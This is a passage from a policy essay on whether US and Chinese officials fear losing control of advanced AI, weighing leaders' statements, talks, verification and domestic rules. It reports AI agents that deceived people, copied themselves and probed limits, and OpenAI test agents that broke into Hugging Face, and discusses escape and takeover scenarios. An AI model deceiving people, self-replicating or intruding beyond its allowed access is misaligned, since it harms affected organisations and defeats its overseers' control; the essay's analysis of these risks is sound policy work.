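But the one point from China would rise. If American laboratories stopped at the edge of the threshold and Chinese ones continued, the Chinese laboratories might reach it in about seven months. A Chinese promise to stop would therefore be worth little at signing but a great deal a year later. The United States would give up something now in return for restraint that China would mostly have to show later, when it would also be most tempted to break its promise.

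It is also unclear why China is not racing. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear intent on building superintelligence. Daniel Remler, a former State Department official, denies that China has fallen behind on purpose. He says the heads of its leading laboratories complain that they have too little computing power, and some doubt they will ever catch up. If he is right, China could start racing as soon as it had enough chips.

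A laggard could also become dangerous without matching the leader's research. In April 2026 the White House's science office accused Chinese actors of copying American models on an industrial scale through distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. The office said the copying deliberately removed the originals' safeguards, though it did not accuse Beijing of endorsing this. Anyone who stole a whole model would get its full abilities at once, but not the engineers who had learned to keep it under control. And a laggard trying to catch up by itself might save time by testing less.

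These three routes could make China an additional source of danger, but two of them, distilling and stealing American models, depend on the United States building dangerous models first. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be about twice as far behind if it could not follow American work closely, which suggests that American restraint would slow China's own research too. American restraint would therefore reduce the risk from both countries, while Chinese restraint would reduce only China's smaller share.

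China's share of the risk is larger for smaller failures, because a system does not have to be the best in the world to cause a national disaster. Chan thinks some Chinese models can already "cause some real trouble". Reuters examined more than 200 documents and found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents using Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested their limits, according to Business Standard's *China's AI agents can lie and scheme, just like their US rivals*. It found no evidence that any had escaped to the wider internet on their own or evaded shutdown. Most of the cases came from controlled experiments, many of which researchers designed to provoke this behaviour. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, suggested that Chinese developers might have to advance further before they had incidents like the American ones. If so, China may have a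 better record because its systems are weaker rather than because its developers are more careful.

Evidence that Chinese developers cut more corners than American ones is mixed. Homeland Security News Wire's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* reports that many Chinese developers withhold details of their internal safety tests, but Khaleej Times reports that some are deliberately limiting their models' hacking abilities. American developers have not set a high standard either, since OpenAI was testing models with reduced safeguards in July and failed to keep them off the internet.

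### Open weights, dependence and secrecy

Open-weight models make it harder to predict which country a failure would hit. A closed American model usually runs on computers that its developer controls or rents, so a failure would probably start there, but a published Chinese model runs wherever people download it. Some of the agents in the Reuters review used Chinese models but did not come from Chinese companies, so a Chinese model's first serious failure could well happen inside an American company. Publishing a model also gives up some control in advance, because the developer cannot shut down other people's copies.

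Open weights also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, to analyse the July attack because leading American models would not process the data it needed to examine, according to Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026). Hugging Face could run the model itself, which kept the attackers' data and any stolen passwords within its own systems. Such models are easier to misuse because they lack American-style guardrails, but here that lack was useful to the defender.

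Dependence on AI matters most in a national disaster. Beijing's strategy of building AI into factories, robots and connected devices may make China less likely to build the first superintelligence, but it would also give a malfunctioning system more to damage. The United States is becoming more dependent too. In late September, the White House was about to launch an AI-driven website for the whole federal government. A fault in an American model should not stop a Chinese factory that runs on a Chinese model, unless the Chinese model acquired the same fault when it was distilled from the American one.

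The same event could also harm the two governments differently. If an AI system flooded China with uncensored political material, the Communist Party could see it as a serious threat to its rule, even if nobody died. An American president would probably not consider the same thing a disaster.

China's political system also affects who would hear about a failure, and how soon. Homeland Security News Wire says that China's 2025 rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, though not necessarily to the public, while American law has no general duty to disclose every such incident. So Beijing might learn of a Chinese incident sooner than Washington would learn of an American one. But outsiders found or exposed several of the 2026 cases, which would be harder in a country where the state controls more of what researchers can publish. The Chinese developer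 Z.ai removed a public list of software flaws from its website and now says there that it will publish future findings through state databases.

If a Chinese system escaped, Americans might have little warning, and the Chinese might not have much more warning if an American system escaped. OpenAI waited 30 days after discovering the Australian intrusion before telling the government of a close American ally.

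## How the United States government sees the danger

A serious loss of control is most likely to begin in an American laboratory, and Americans would probably be among the first harmed. If a shared danger can persuade a leading state to accept limits, the effect should be visible in Washington. American officials have often talked about the dangers of AI since 2023, but they have usually meant threats from criminals or China rather than loss of control.

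### Two presidents

President Biden's officials did mean loss of control when they spoke of the danger. The two governments held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, in 2023, and their delegations met in Geneva the next year. Four people who attended the Geneva meeting told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans raised runaway AI and that the Chinese side treated it as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. The Americans had made it easy to change the subject, because they were warning Beijing about a common danger while restricting its supply of advanced chips. They held two of the three fears, but only the one behind the chip restrictions had affected China.

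Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks but found the team "far more laissez-faire". Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, were more hopeful. They noted that in January 2025 Trump had spoken of AI becoming "the rabbit that gets away", which sounds like loss of control. They thought a president who bargained over shared interests without asking for shared values might find a deal with Beijing easier than his predecessors had. They also cited the policy scholar Dean Ball, who argued that Republicans might focus on catastrophic risks, while Biden's officials had tended to bundle AI policy with social issues.

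Little in the rest of 2025 supported their hope. In December Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. According to *ABŞ maliyyə naziri* (2025), a story by the Azerbaijani news agency Report, Trump said that AI could have only one winner, most likely the United States or China. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, added that Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, would be pointless if Chinese AI could get past it.

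### What Mythos changed

Mythos, the Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding software flaws, changed the administration's mind about talking to China. By the week of the Beijing summit in May 2026, Sullivan said the administration's lack of interest had "all changed in the past few weeks". Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm about the model in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel. But Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said in the same article that "almost no" American policymakers wanted formal talks with China on governing AI, because they thought the winner of the race would take everything. Within days, Trump and Xi agreed to hold such talks.

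Most of the evidence suggests that the government was alarmed about a hacking tool that criminals might get hold of, rather than a model that its makers might fail to control. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that the delegations in Beijing planned a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the strongest models. The Treasury was already working with the 11 largest American banks to repair their software, and meant to move on to smaller ones. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) traces Bessent's larger role in AI policy to warnings from financial institutions that advanced models could expose critical infrastructure, including the Federal Reserve systems that banks use to send each other money. Bank leaders had long raised similar concerns, which Mythos seems to have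 made urgent.

The remedies also fit a fear of misuse better than a fear of losing control. Repairing bank software protects against a thief who has a copy of Mythos, but much less against a system that escapes during testing. Over the summer, parts of the administration reversed course and supported a loose federal framework for releasing the most advanced models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running in a test inside OpenAI, so a rule that covered only releases would not have stopped them.

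The emergency channel is the exception because it could address dangers other than crime. A government could use it to warn its rival that an American or Chinese company had lost track of its own system. But it could also be used to warn of criminal attacks, and in May a senior official said the administration had not yet decided what form it would take.

### Trump's remarks, side by side

Trump has said enough about AI for either side of the debate to quote him.

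| Date | Occasion | What he said | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| **January 2025** | Early in his second term | AI could be "the rabbit that gets away" | Loss of control |
| **December 2025** | Signing the order against state AI laws | There can be only one winner | The rival |
| **September 2026** | Phone call to Nvidia's chief executive, on stage at a conference | "The whole thing is a hoax" | Denies loss of control |
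| **September 2026** | Social media posts | "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" | The rival |
| **8 November 2026** | Interview on CBS's *60 Minutes* | "I don't mind guardrails", unless they put America in "a deep second position" | Mainly the rival |
| **November 2026** | Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen | AI is "almost completely good", but "we have to watch it" | Unclear |

Trump's "hoax" remark is the only flat denial. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reports that he had just said "The AI will not be taking over the rest of the world", so he was dismissing loss of control, not a smaller worry. He suggested that people who attacked AI were playing into the hands of others, perhaps the Chinese, who did not want it to succeed. In the same month he wrote that only China was happy about a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite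 warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reports his view that the only safeguard the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT".

By November Trump sounded more open to AI safeguards. The Indian Express's *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* notes that he had previously preferred to let technology companies police themselves, and that it remains unclear how far his new openness goes. The Democrats had just won the midterm elections and he said he would work with them on safeguards, so the election may explain the change as well as any new fear of AI does.

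The interviewer, the columnist Ross Douthat, told him that some of the industry's leaders speak of a 10 per cent chance that AI will destroy humanity. Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* reports that he replied that China would have the technology anyway, and that the risk was less real than people claimed and could be managed by the Justice Department. He added that he had advised the head of one large AI company to prepare to go to prison. That threat might make an executive more careful, but it would not help against a system that had already escaped human control.

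This is close to the earlier example in which America builds superintelligence, despite a 10 per cent risk of losing control, because China might build it too. Trump treats China's success as certain and the danger as small, and both assumptions strengthen the case for building.

He also told Douthat that China had no guardrails, though according to the Los Angeles Times, China already had a process for governing the release of advanced models, similar to the one the administration came to support. If China did lack safeguards, it would be more likely to lose control of a powerful system, and Americans would have reason to want Chinese safeguards as well as their own. Trump concluded instead that American rules could cost America its lead, which follows only if the danger is that China succeeds.

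Two of his conditions leave more room for an agreement than they seem to. Rules that narrowed the American lead without ending it would not put the country in "a deep second position". And in Shenzhen, VOA reports, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", which fits a United Nations agency better than a bargain between two presidents. But in the same remarks he also ruled out "anything to control or stifle" the technology, which would include a limit on superintelligence.

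### Bessent's speech and Bessent's interviews

Bessent gave the plainest official statement of a shared danger in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York on 10 November. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which summarises the text the Treasury released, he said that on Trump's orders the United States had begun a dialogue with China on superintelligence, to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct channel for promptly alerting each other to serious incidents involving their own models. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him on "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", but also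 quotes his warning to "harbor no illusions" about how far the two countries differ.

The alert channel comes closest to reflecting a fear of losing control, because each side would be reporting its own failures. The phrase about human judgement may mean less than it appears to. After the Shenzhen summit the following week, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, but VOA could not find this understanding in any written statement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. The resulting mistakes could kill people. A rule that keeps people in the decision addresses this danger, which comes from a person trusting a faulty tool, but it would not restrain a system that its makers could no longer stop.

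In interviews, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has ranked the fears differently. In April he said, "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over" (Miami Herald, *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*). In June he put the danger of China getting ahead above concerns about safety and jobs (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In July he threatened Chinese developers with sanctions (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*). In September he said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

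Taken literally, Bessent's "nothing else would matter" means that a Chinese victory would be as bad as anything that could happen, including a loss of control. A government that believed this would keep building AI even if it thought it was nearly as likely to lose control as China was to win. Bessent was probably not thinking about loss of control at all, but that would also be informative, since he is one of the people in charge of the administration's AI policy.

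After Shenzhen, Bessent returned to the earlier theme. Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos* reports his claims on CNBC that any AI-based attack now comes from Chinese models, which he called dangerous, and that America's best defence is to keep its own laboratories ahead. The July attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI's agents, so the first claim can be true only if he meant attacks that people launch on purpose, which leaves out loss of control. He also turned a fear of criminals, which China could share, into a complaint about China.

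A prepared speech a week before a summit will stress common ground, and a television interview for American investors will stress American strength, so neither directly shows what Bessent believes. In both settings, though, he holds that the talks depend on the American lead and that the United States should not trade away that lead to get talks.

### The case for staying ahead

Bessent argues that leading in AI gives the United States leverage over China. He said in May that there would be no discussions if China were leading, and in June that the Chinese were talking "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead". He also argues that the leader can spread its own standards, and told CNBC that the administration would put American best practices and values into the new models and then "roll those out to the world".

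Sarah Heck, who runs public policy at Anthropic, argued more broadly at a Politico forum in September that the United States had to keep its lead. Asked how the company's approach to regulation would change if Democrats won Congress, she said: "You cannot do safety from second place." Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it has some merit. If another country has the most powerful system, careful rules at home do nothing to prevent that system from failing. The country that is behind also has no comparable system to test, so it may not learn about a new danger until the danger arrives.

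Mythos is probably the best evidence for her position. Anthropic built it first and limited access to it, so American banks had a chance to repair their software before criminals had a similar tool. Anthropic could do this without a treaty because it had a lead and was willing to use it. If a leading Chinese developer had reached the same ability first and published its model as usual, banks and criminals would have got it on the same day.

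A developer with a seven-month lead can also use some of that time for testing and still be first. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader chooses more safety as its lead grows. The lead-first position is therefore compatible with a strong fear of losing control, which Heck's company has long professed.

### Why critics doubt that the lead is enough

The Mythos example is about misuse, where being first lets the leader protect itself before anyone else can attack. But with loss of control, the first country to build a dangerous system is also the first to face the risk. OpenAI was among the world's leading developers when its agents broke into Hugging Face, and its lead did not help it notice the break-in. Heck may be right that a country can't secure its safety from second place, but it doesn't follow that being first would make it safe.

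The lead also helps safety only if laboratories use it to take more time. Each month that an American laboratory uses for extra testing gives China a month to catch up, so a government that refuses to let the lead shrink cannot use it to be careful. A seven-month lead would allow at most seven months of delay, after which the two countries would be level. Officials who say that America must stay ahead to be safe seldom say how much of the lead they would give up for safety, and Qian found that people in Washington had no clear answer.

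Brundage and Werner doubt that America's lead in AI will last long enough to be decisive. China has plenty of skilled engineers and mainly lacks computing power, and Washington can delay its access to that but not block it forever. Export controls have slowed China's progress but also pushed its researchers to do more with each chip. Because a tenfold increase in computing power improves performance by much less than tenfold, America's extra hardware brings diminishing returns. They expect China to have very powerful AI even if America's is better. Since they wrote in April 2025, Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones, which is consistent with that expectation.

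The argument about diminishing returns is weaker if AI systems start to design their own successors, because a small advantage at that moment could matter a great deal. But Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk from AI, calls the same moment the most likely "point of no return". If he is right, the country that reaches that point first may not control what it has built. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. His doubt is awkward for those who put gaining the lead first, because his own company is trying to do so.

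Pursuing the lead in AI may also make China more dangerous. If Beijing came to see American AI as a threat to the Communist Party's survival, Brundage and Werner think it might cut corners on safety, bring forward an invasion of Taiwan, or merge its laboratories into one national champion. They also think it could build a data centre of five or ten gigawatts much faster than the United States could. They would have the United States keep competing but assure Beijing that it did not intend to use AI to undermine China's government, an assurance that a statement like "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" contradicts.

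A Chinese official could repeat Heck's sentence word for word. If safety requires being in first place, both governments have to race for it, and at least one will fail.

### Doubts about checking

Officials who might accept a deal in principle also doubt that anyone could verify or enforce it. Shortly before Xi's September visit, the Los Angeles Times reported that top officials had these doubts and that Trump's team was divided over whether to negotiate with China at all. The White House was considering a meeting with AI executives around the summit, without inviting the Chinese. Scott Kennedy, also of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, thought that a result with few guardrails would probably suit Trump and Xi "just fine".

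The doubt is reasonable because satellites reveal so little. Brundage and Werner answer that the two countries would have to learn how to check each other, probably by tracking the use of computing power. They cite as a precedent the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured each other's underground nuclear tests to find out whether their instruments could be used to verify a treaty. A government that feared losing control of AI might treat verification as urgent, and Washington could begin working on it before deciding whether it wanted an agreement.

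The demand for verification is also evidence of how frightened the officials are. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a leader that is well ahead and frightened enough pauses even if the laggard races, so a leader that insists on proof from China is probably less frightened than that. The model is crude, and real officials also worry about voters and generals. Even so, the United States could regulate its own laboratories without Chinese inspectors, and in September Trump rejected calls to slow development because he thought regulation would give ground to China.

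### Congress

Members of Congress speak more directly about losing control of AI than anyone else in the American government. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, has taken advice from ControlAI on the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, shared Wang's essay in November and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, saying "it can't wait until 2027". Both treat the technology as the danger, whichever country builds it.

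An American ban alone could not remove the risk that China builds a superintelligence, as Leahy accepts. He wants Washington to treat superintelligence as a core national security threat and to seek an international system in which each country monitors the other. So the ban's supporters need verification as much as the officials who doubt that verification can work.

### Would winning end the danger?

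Members of the administration disagree about the danger, though less than their quotations suggest. In 2026 its actions dealt more with criminals and China than with American laboratories. It helped banks repair their software, threatened Chinese developers with sanctions and kept some restrictions on chips. The framework for releases might reduce misuse, and the incident channel might limit the damage after a loss of control. None of these measures would prevent an American company from building a system it could not control.

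Ansari and Leahy think the danger would reach the United States even if the country won the AI race. Trump's rabbit remark and Bessent's "shared risks" are compatible with that view, but neither man has said that winning would leave the country exposed. Trump's usual position is nearly the opposite, that the winner can manage whatever risk remains. He may be right about systems like today's, which their makers can still switch off. But the argument from shared danger is about systems that nobody could switch off, and Trump told Douthat, in effect, that he did not expect such a system.

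A government with so little fear of losing control of AI might still agree to slow down alongside China, since it would keep its lead. But a ban on superintelligence would require the United States to give up a race that Trump expects to win.

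## How the Chinese government sees the danger

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, once one country is well ahead, whether both pause depends on the other country's fear. Beijing's view of the danger therefore matters at least as much as Washington's. Chinese leaders have repeatedly said that AI must stay under human control. But their most detailed warnings are about foreign enemies, and they often mention control alongside complaints about American chip restrictions.

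### Geneva, May 2024

Before Chinese and American officials met in Geneva, both governments had signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that AI could do catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of control (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, 2025). Yet in Geneva the Chinese delegation dismissed the danger as academic and turned to export controls. Later that month China stayed out of the intergovernmental statement at an AI summit in Seoul, although the Chinese developer Zhipu AI joined the companies' pledges there. The Bletchley Declaration had not committed China to anything specific, whereas private talks with the Americans might have led to limits.

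Jake Sullivan gives two explanations. The first is that American proposals look like a trap to Beijing. The second is that Chinese officials were "not as AGI-pilled" as Americans, as he told the Los Angeles Times, meaning they were less convinced that human-level AI was coming and would change everything. Talk of losing control therefore struck them as abstract and not very relevant to how AI was spreading through China.

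Better terms or good inspections might win over a government that suspects a trap, but they wouldn't persuade one that thinks the danger far-fetched. Disbelief also matters in the model, where a laggard that thinks a loss of control unlikely must expect it to do far more harm before it will pause than a laggard that thinks it likely.

Chinese officials had ordinary reasons for disbelief. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies says the Chinese see "multiple races", of which building AGI is only one. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says Chinese companies also have far less money than American ones. In May 2026 investors valued OpenAI at close to $800 billion and the leading listed Chinese developers at about $20 billion. Some people in Washington still suspect that China has a secret AGI programme,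 because they can't believe Beijing would ignore something so important.

The United States and China reached their agreement on AI and nuclear weapons in Peru in November 2024 despite distrust and disbelief, and although the Biden administration had repeatedly tightened its chip controls. But neither side had to give up anything it wanted, so the agreement is weak evidence of what Beijing would concede.

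### What "out of control" means in Chinese

Some of the difficulty is in the language, because Chinese officials use *kekong*, "controllable", and *shikong*, "out of control", and neither word refers specifically to an AI system that resists its makers. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, reports that Chinese literature had no established definition of loss of control for AI and that writers mostly treated it as the opposite of control. The glossary distinguishes between a person or machine no longer working according to the rules or people's wishes, and people losing the ability to operate and manage something.

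Only the second sense comes close to what the Bletchley signatories meant. The first would cover a chatbot that breaks a censorship rule or a factory robot that drops its load. Because the word alone does not show which sense a speaker intends, an American who hears a Chinese official promise to stop AI from getting out of control may think of an escaped superintelligence when the official means a fault that a company could quickly fix.

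### Xi's five sentences

Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 is the most authoritative Chinese statement on the subject. He made four points, on open development, security, cultural diversity and global governance. The security passage in the official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), is five sentences long.

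Xi begins by asking countries to be more aware of risk and to keep AI "secure and controllable". He then calls AI a trusted tool for humanity. He asks countries to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" that AI may cause, but does not list these risks. He recommends laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to improve security, reduce misuse and keep AI "always under human control". He also asks everyone to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and placing one country's security above that of others.

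The list ends with human control, right after misuse. Xi might have meant human control as the purpose of all the other measures or as one more concern. The word "always" suggests he was thinking of more than criminals, and earlier in the speech he asked how people should get along with "thinking machines". But he does not explain in this passage how people could lose control or how bad that would be.

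Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), a commentary the state news agency published two days later, gives biased algorithms, information bubbles and the misuse of data as examples of what can go wrong, and warns that AI out of control could undermine human welfare. It also quotes Xi's instruction that measures against loss of control (*shikong*) must improve in good time. Xi himself therefore refers to loss of control, though the commentary's examples are mostly everyday harms.

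Xi's fifth sentence is aimed at the United States, which justifies its restrictions on chip sales on grounds of national security. By putting this complaint in the passage on risk, he presents the restrictions as part of the safety problem. The Xinhua reporters make the argument explicit, writing that technical barriers and politicised cooperation will only widen gaps between countries and increase risk. This is reasonable for some dangers, because a country without computing power or trained people can't easily test the systems it imports. It is a poor argument about loss of control, because giving more countries the hardware to build the most powerful systems would create more places where one could escape.

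None of Xi's four remedies would limit how capable AI becomes. He wants AI, like a fine horse, to gallop "with both speed and stability", and the Xinhua reporters assure readers that safety does not mean putting AI in shackles. Laws, monitoring and warning systems can all operate without slowing laboratories down. Emergency response is the only remedy that would help after an AI escaped control, and it fits the incident channel that the two governments agreed to set up in September. Xi also wants a global framework in which the United Nations plays an important role, and he presented a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, as a Chinese contribution. He did not propose a bargain between Beijing and Washington.

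### Chen Yixin's six risks

On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, who runs the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, published a long article in a magazine of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Chen did not mention the calls to slow AI development, and Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) found no sign that the timing was coordinated, though the article could easily be read as a reply to Dario Amodei, who had called for a slower pace the day before.

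*中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site JRJ, reproduces the minister of state security's account of six risks from AI. The last column of the table sorts them by who or what would cause the harm.

| Chen's risk | His main examples | Source of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Political security** | Deepfakes, AI-written rumours and automated accounts | "Hostile forces" and people with ulterior motives |
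| **Hacking** | Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which make attacks cheaper and easier | Some countries and organisations |
| **Stolen secrets** | Spies' data-gathering tools, Chinese users of foreign AI, insecure open-source agents | Mainly foreign intelligence agencies |
| **Unequal development** | Chip restrictions, closed models, control of standards | Countries with a lead in AI, chiefly the United States |
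| **Social order** | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, automated decisions for which nobody clearly answers | Faulty systems and outdated laws |
| **Warfare** | The use of AI in the American and Israeli war with Iran | Rival armies |

None of the six dangers is loss of control. The nearest is the fifth, on social order, where the harm comes from the systems themselves. Chen worries that algorithms may amplify prejudice, that nobody will know whom to hold responsible, and that the law can't keep up. A regulator could deal with all of this by switching the system off. On hacking, he describes a new stage in which attack and defence are fully automatic and AI fights AI. The machines in his account are still working for somebody, even though this sounds like a loss of human control.

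The American model Mythos alarmed both governments in May, but for different reasons. The US government worried that criminals would get hold of it, a fear the Chinese government could share. Chen names Mythos as an example of what "some countries and organisations" can now do to China's critical infrastructure. A Chinese planner could reasonably count the US government among the dangerous parties that had access to the model.

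Chen's remedies also favor building AI over restraining it. He wants Party leadership over AI, closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews and a platform for monitoring risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). He also wants more research on chips, development software and basic theory, and faster construction of national data and computing networks, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*. If the danger is that foreigners have better AI, building better Chinese AI is a sensible response. Most of Chen's article is about how much a country loses by coming second, which the model calls *W*, the winner's advantage. A higher *W* makes a laggard harder to satisfy. Even a large increase in Chinese fear of AI can therefore make a pause less likely.

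Chen's introduction, translated in Cowhig (2026), *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, supports the same reading. It summarises what Xi has said about governing AI. The first lesson is that AI is a strategic technology China must develop. The second is that innovation is the primary driving force and security the baseline requirement, so safety sets a minimum standard but does not decide the pace of development.

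Chen's job partly explains his choice of dangers. A head of intelligence will naturally write about spies, rumours and foreign hackers, and the science minister might have listed other dangers. Chen's omission of loss of control shows only what his own ministry worries about most. The ministry does know about AI systems that escape their limits. Four days after the article appeared, it publicised the case of the German wiki, though Chen's list had included nothing of the kind.

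### How outsiders read the article

The New York Times report on the article, which Infobae published in Spanish, contrasted Chen with Americans who fear that AI could escape human control or threaten humanity. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, told the paper that Beijing was approaching the coming talks through "a lens of rivalry" and would never trade political security or control over its data for an international safety agreement. Bloomberg also found that Chen saw risk mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry. The six risks support both reports. But Gao's claim that Beijing would never make such a trade goes further than the text, because Chen also called for international cooperation and fair international rules.

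Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the warning was broader than earlier ones, which had dealt with problems in particular products, such as a security flaw in some versions of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Chen was describing a general change in the dangers China faces, and Chan thinks this shows that Beijing is taking the new tools seriously. He gives the example of a deepfake of Xi making an announcement he never made, which could cause chaos. He expects Beijing to conclude that it must act faster and use AI to repair its own weaknesses. Beijing's concern is real and grew in 2026, but it is about being attacked.

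### The Foreign Ministry's two answers

The Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, seemed to give opposite answers to the American warnings on consecutive days. On Monday 14 September, according to the New York Times report, he complained of "threat narratives" and "malicious competition" that would make it harder for countries to regulate AI together. On Tuesday, according to Rediff's *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance* (2026), he called for prompt safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control".

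Guo's two answers are compatible because he was asked different questions. On Monday a reporter asked whether China's AI industry threatened the United States. The New York Times summarised his reply as accusing American companies of exaggerating the dangers of AI, but in the words it quotes, he rejected the idea that China is the danger. On Tuesday he was asked about American researchers who feared that AI could kill everyone. He did not dispute the fear, and said that no country or company could solve the problem alone and that the United Nations should take the main role.

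The phrase about safeguards in Guo's Tuesday statement closely follows a line of Xi's that Xinhua quoted in July, so Guo was repeating a formula rather than reacting to the American warnings. This shows that the formula is official policy, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone in the ministry was worried by the warnings.

Amodei's essay also shows why Beijing suspects a trap. He argued for slowing AI development, but he also wanted democracies to keep their lead over China and supported chip restrictions that would widen it. The Global Times, a tabloid run by the Communist Party, called his plan to contain China an unrealistic delusion. A Chinese official who agreed with Amodei about the danger would still have to reject the part of his proposal meant to keep China behind, and an official who doubted the danger could say that part was the essay's real purpose.

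### Rules for Chinese companies

Most of the government's practical work on AI safety consists of domestic rules. *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), from TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, applies mainly to companies. A second version followed in 2025 and a third on 14 September 2026, the day after Chen's article. Rediff reports that the third version revises the classification of AI risks and recommends technical safeguards. The yearly updates are a sign that officials take safety seriously as a domestic matter. The framework requires nothing from the United States, and it gives Americans no way to check whether Chinese companies comply.

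The Party's explanations of this policy now include loss of control. Zhang (2026), in *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*, a *People's Daily* article of 1 December, separates risks within AI systems and their uses, such as invented answers, misused data and deepfakes, from the risks that follow from them. The second group includes harm to public safety and ethics from systems out of control and from malicious misuse. Zhang recommends special monitoring of high-risk systems, audit records and a human backstop. Zhang Hongshi runs a provincial academy of social sciences, so he is probably a better guide to approved wording than to the leaders' priorities. He supports sharing information about risks with other countries, provided China protects its national security and development interests.

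Siddiqui and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of Chinese and American documents on AI. In April 2024 they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American texts, including laws, standards, company white papers and the reports that accompany new models. Bilingual researchers read the texts line by line and tagged 430 passages by type of risk and type of remedy. Two of the researchers then judged separately how far the countries agreed on each type and resolved their own disagreements by discussion.

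They found strong agreement that AI should be reliable and that users should know how it works, and moderate agreement on what they call dangerous capabilities. The second result supports the argument from shared danger less than it seems to, because the category combines several different capabilities. Agreement was fairly strong on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. On systems that act autonomously, copy themselves or evade human control, they found "some evidence" of Chinese concern and much wider discussion in the United States.

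Chinese documents also classified dangers differently. A state-linked institute that tests models put hazardous chemicals under "content security", next to gambling and pornography. The standards committee mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a draft safety standard in 2024 and removed them from a later one. A regulator who treats a recipe for nerve gas as forbidden content will look for it in a chatbot's answers and will be less likely to ask what a system might do unprompted.

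The study has limits as a guide to 2026. It left out international declarations, such as Bletchley, to focus on what each government told its own public. Executive-branch documents supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, many of them from an order by President Biden that Trump has since cancelled. Several of the study's researchers work at organisations that favour cooperation on AI safety, and one of these, the Safe AI Forum, helps run meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. They were looking for common ground, and their finding about autonomy is more convincing because it went against their hopes. The difference between the two governments may have narrowed since then, but partly because Washington now says less about losing control.

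### Chinese scientists and scholars

Some Chinese scientists have feared loss of control for years. At a 2024 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on "red lines" that AI should not cross, including copying itself without permission and deceiving regulators. Their statement from London in April 2026 was about misuse. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reports their warning that groups with little technical skill could within a year have some of a state's hacking abilities. The organisers had chosen AI-driven attacks as the topic, so the change of subject does not show that the scientists had stopped worrying about loss of control.

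Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, has also written about AI catastrophe. *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (Weng, 2025) uses the Chernobyl nuclear accident as a metaphor for the worst that AI could do, criticises earlier research for treating AI as an ordinary social risk, and recommends safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems. A student's paper is not policy, but it shows that a scholar inside the Party's institutions can discuss disaster without treating it as an American fantasy.

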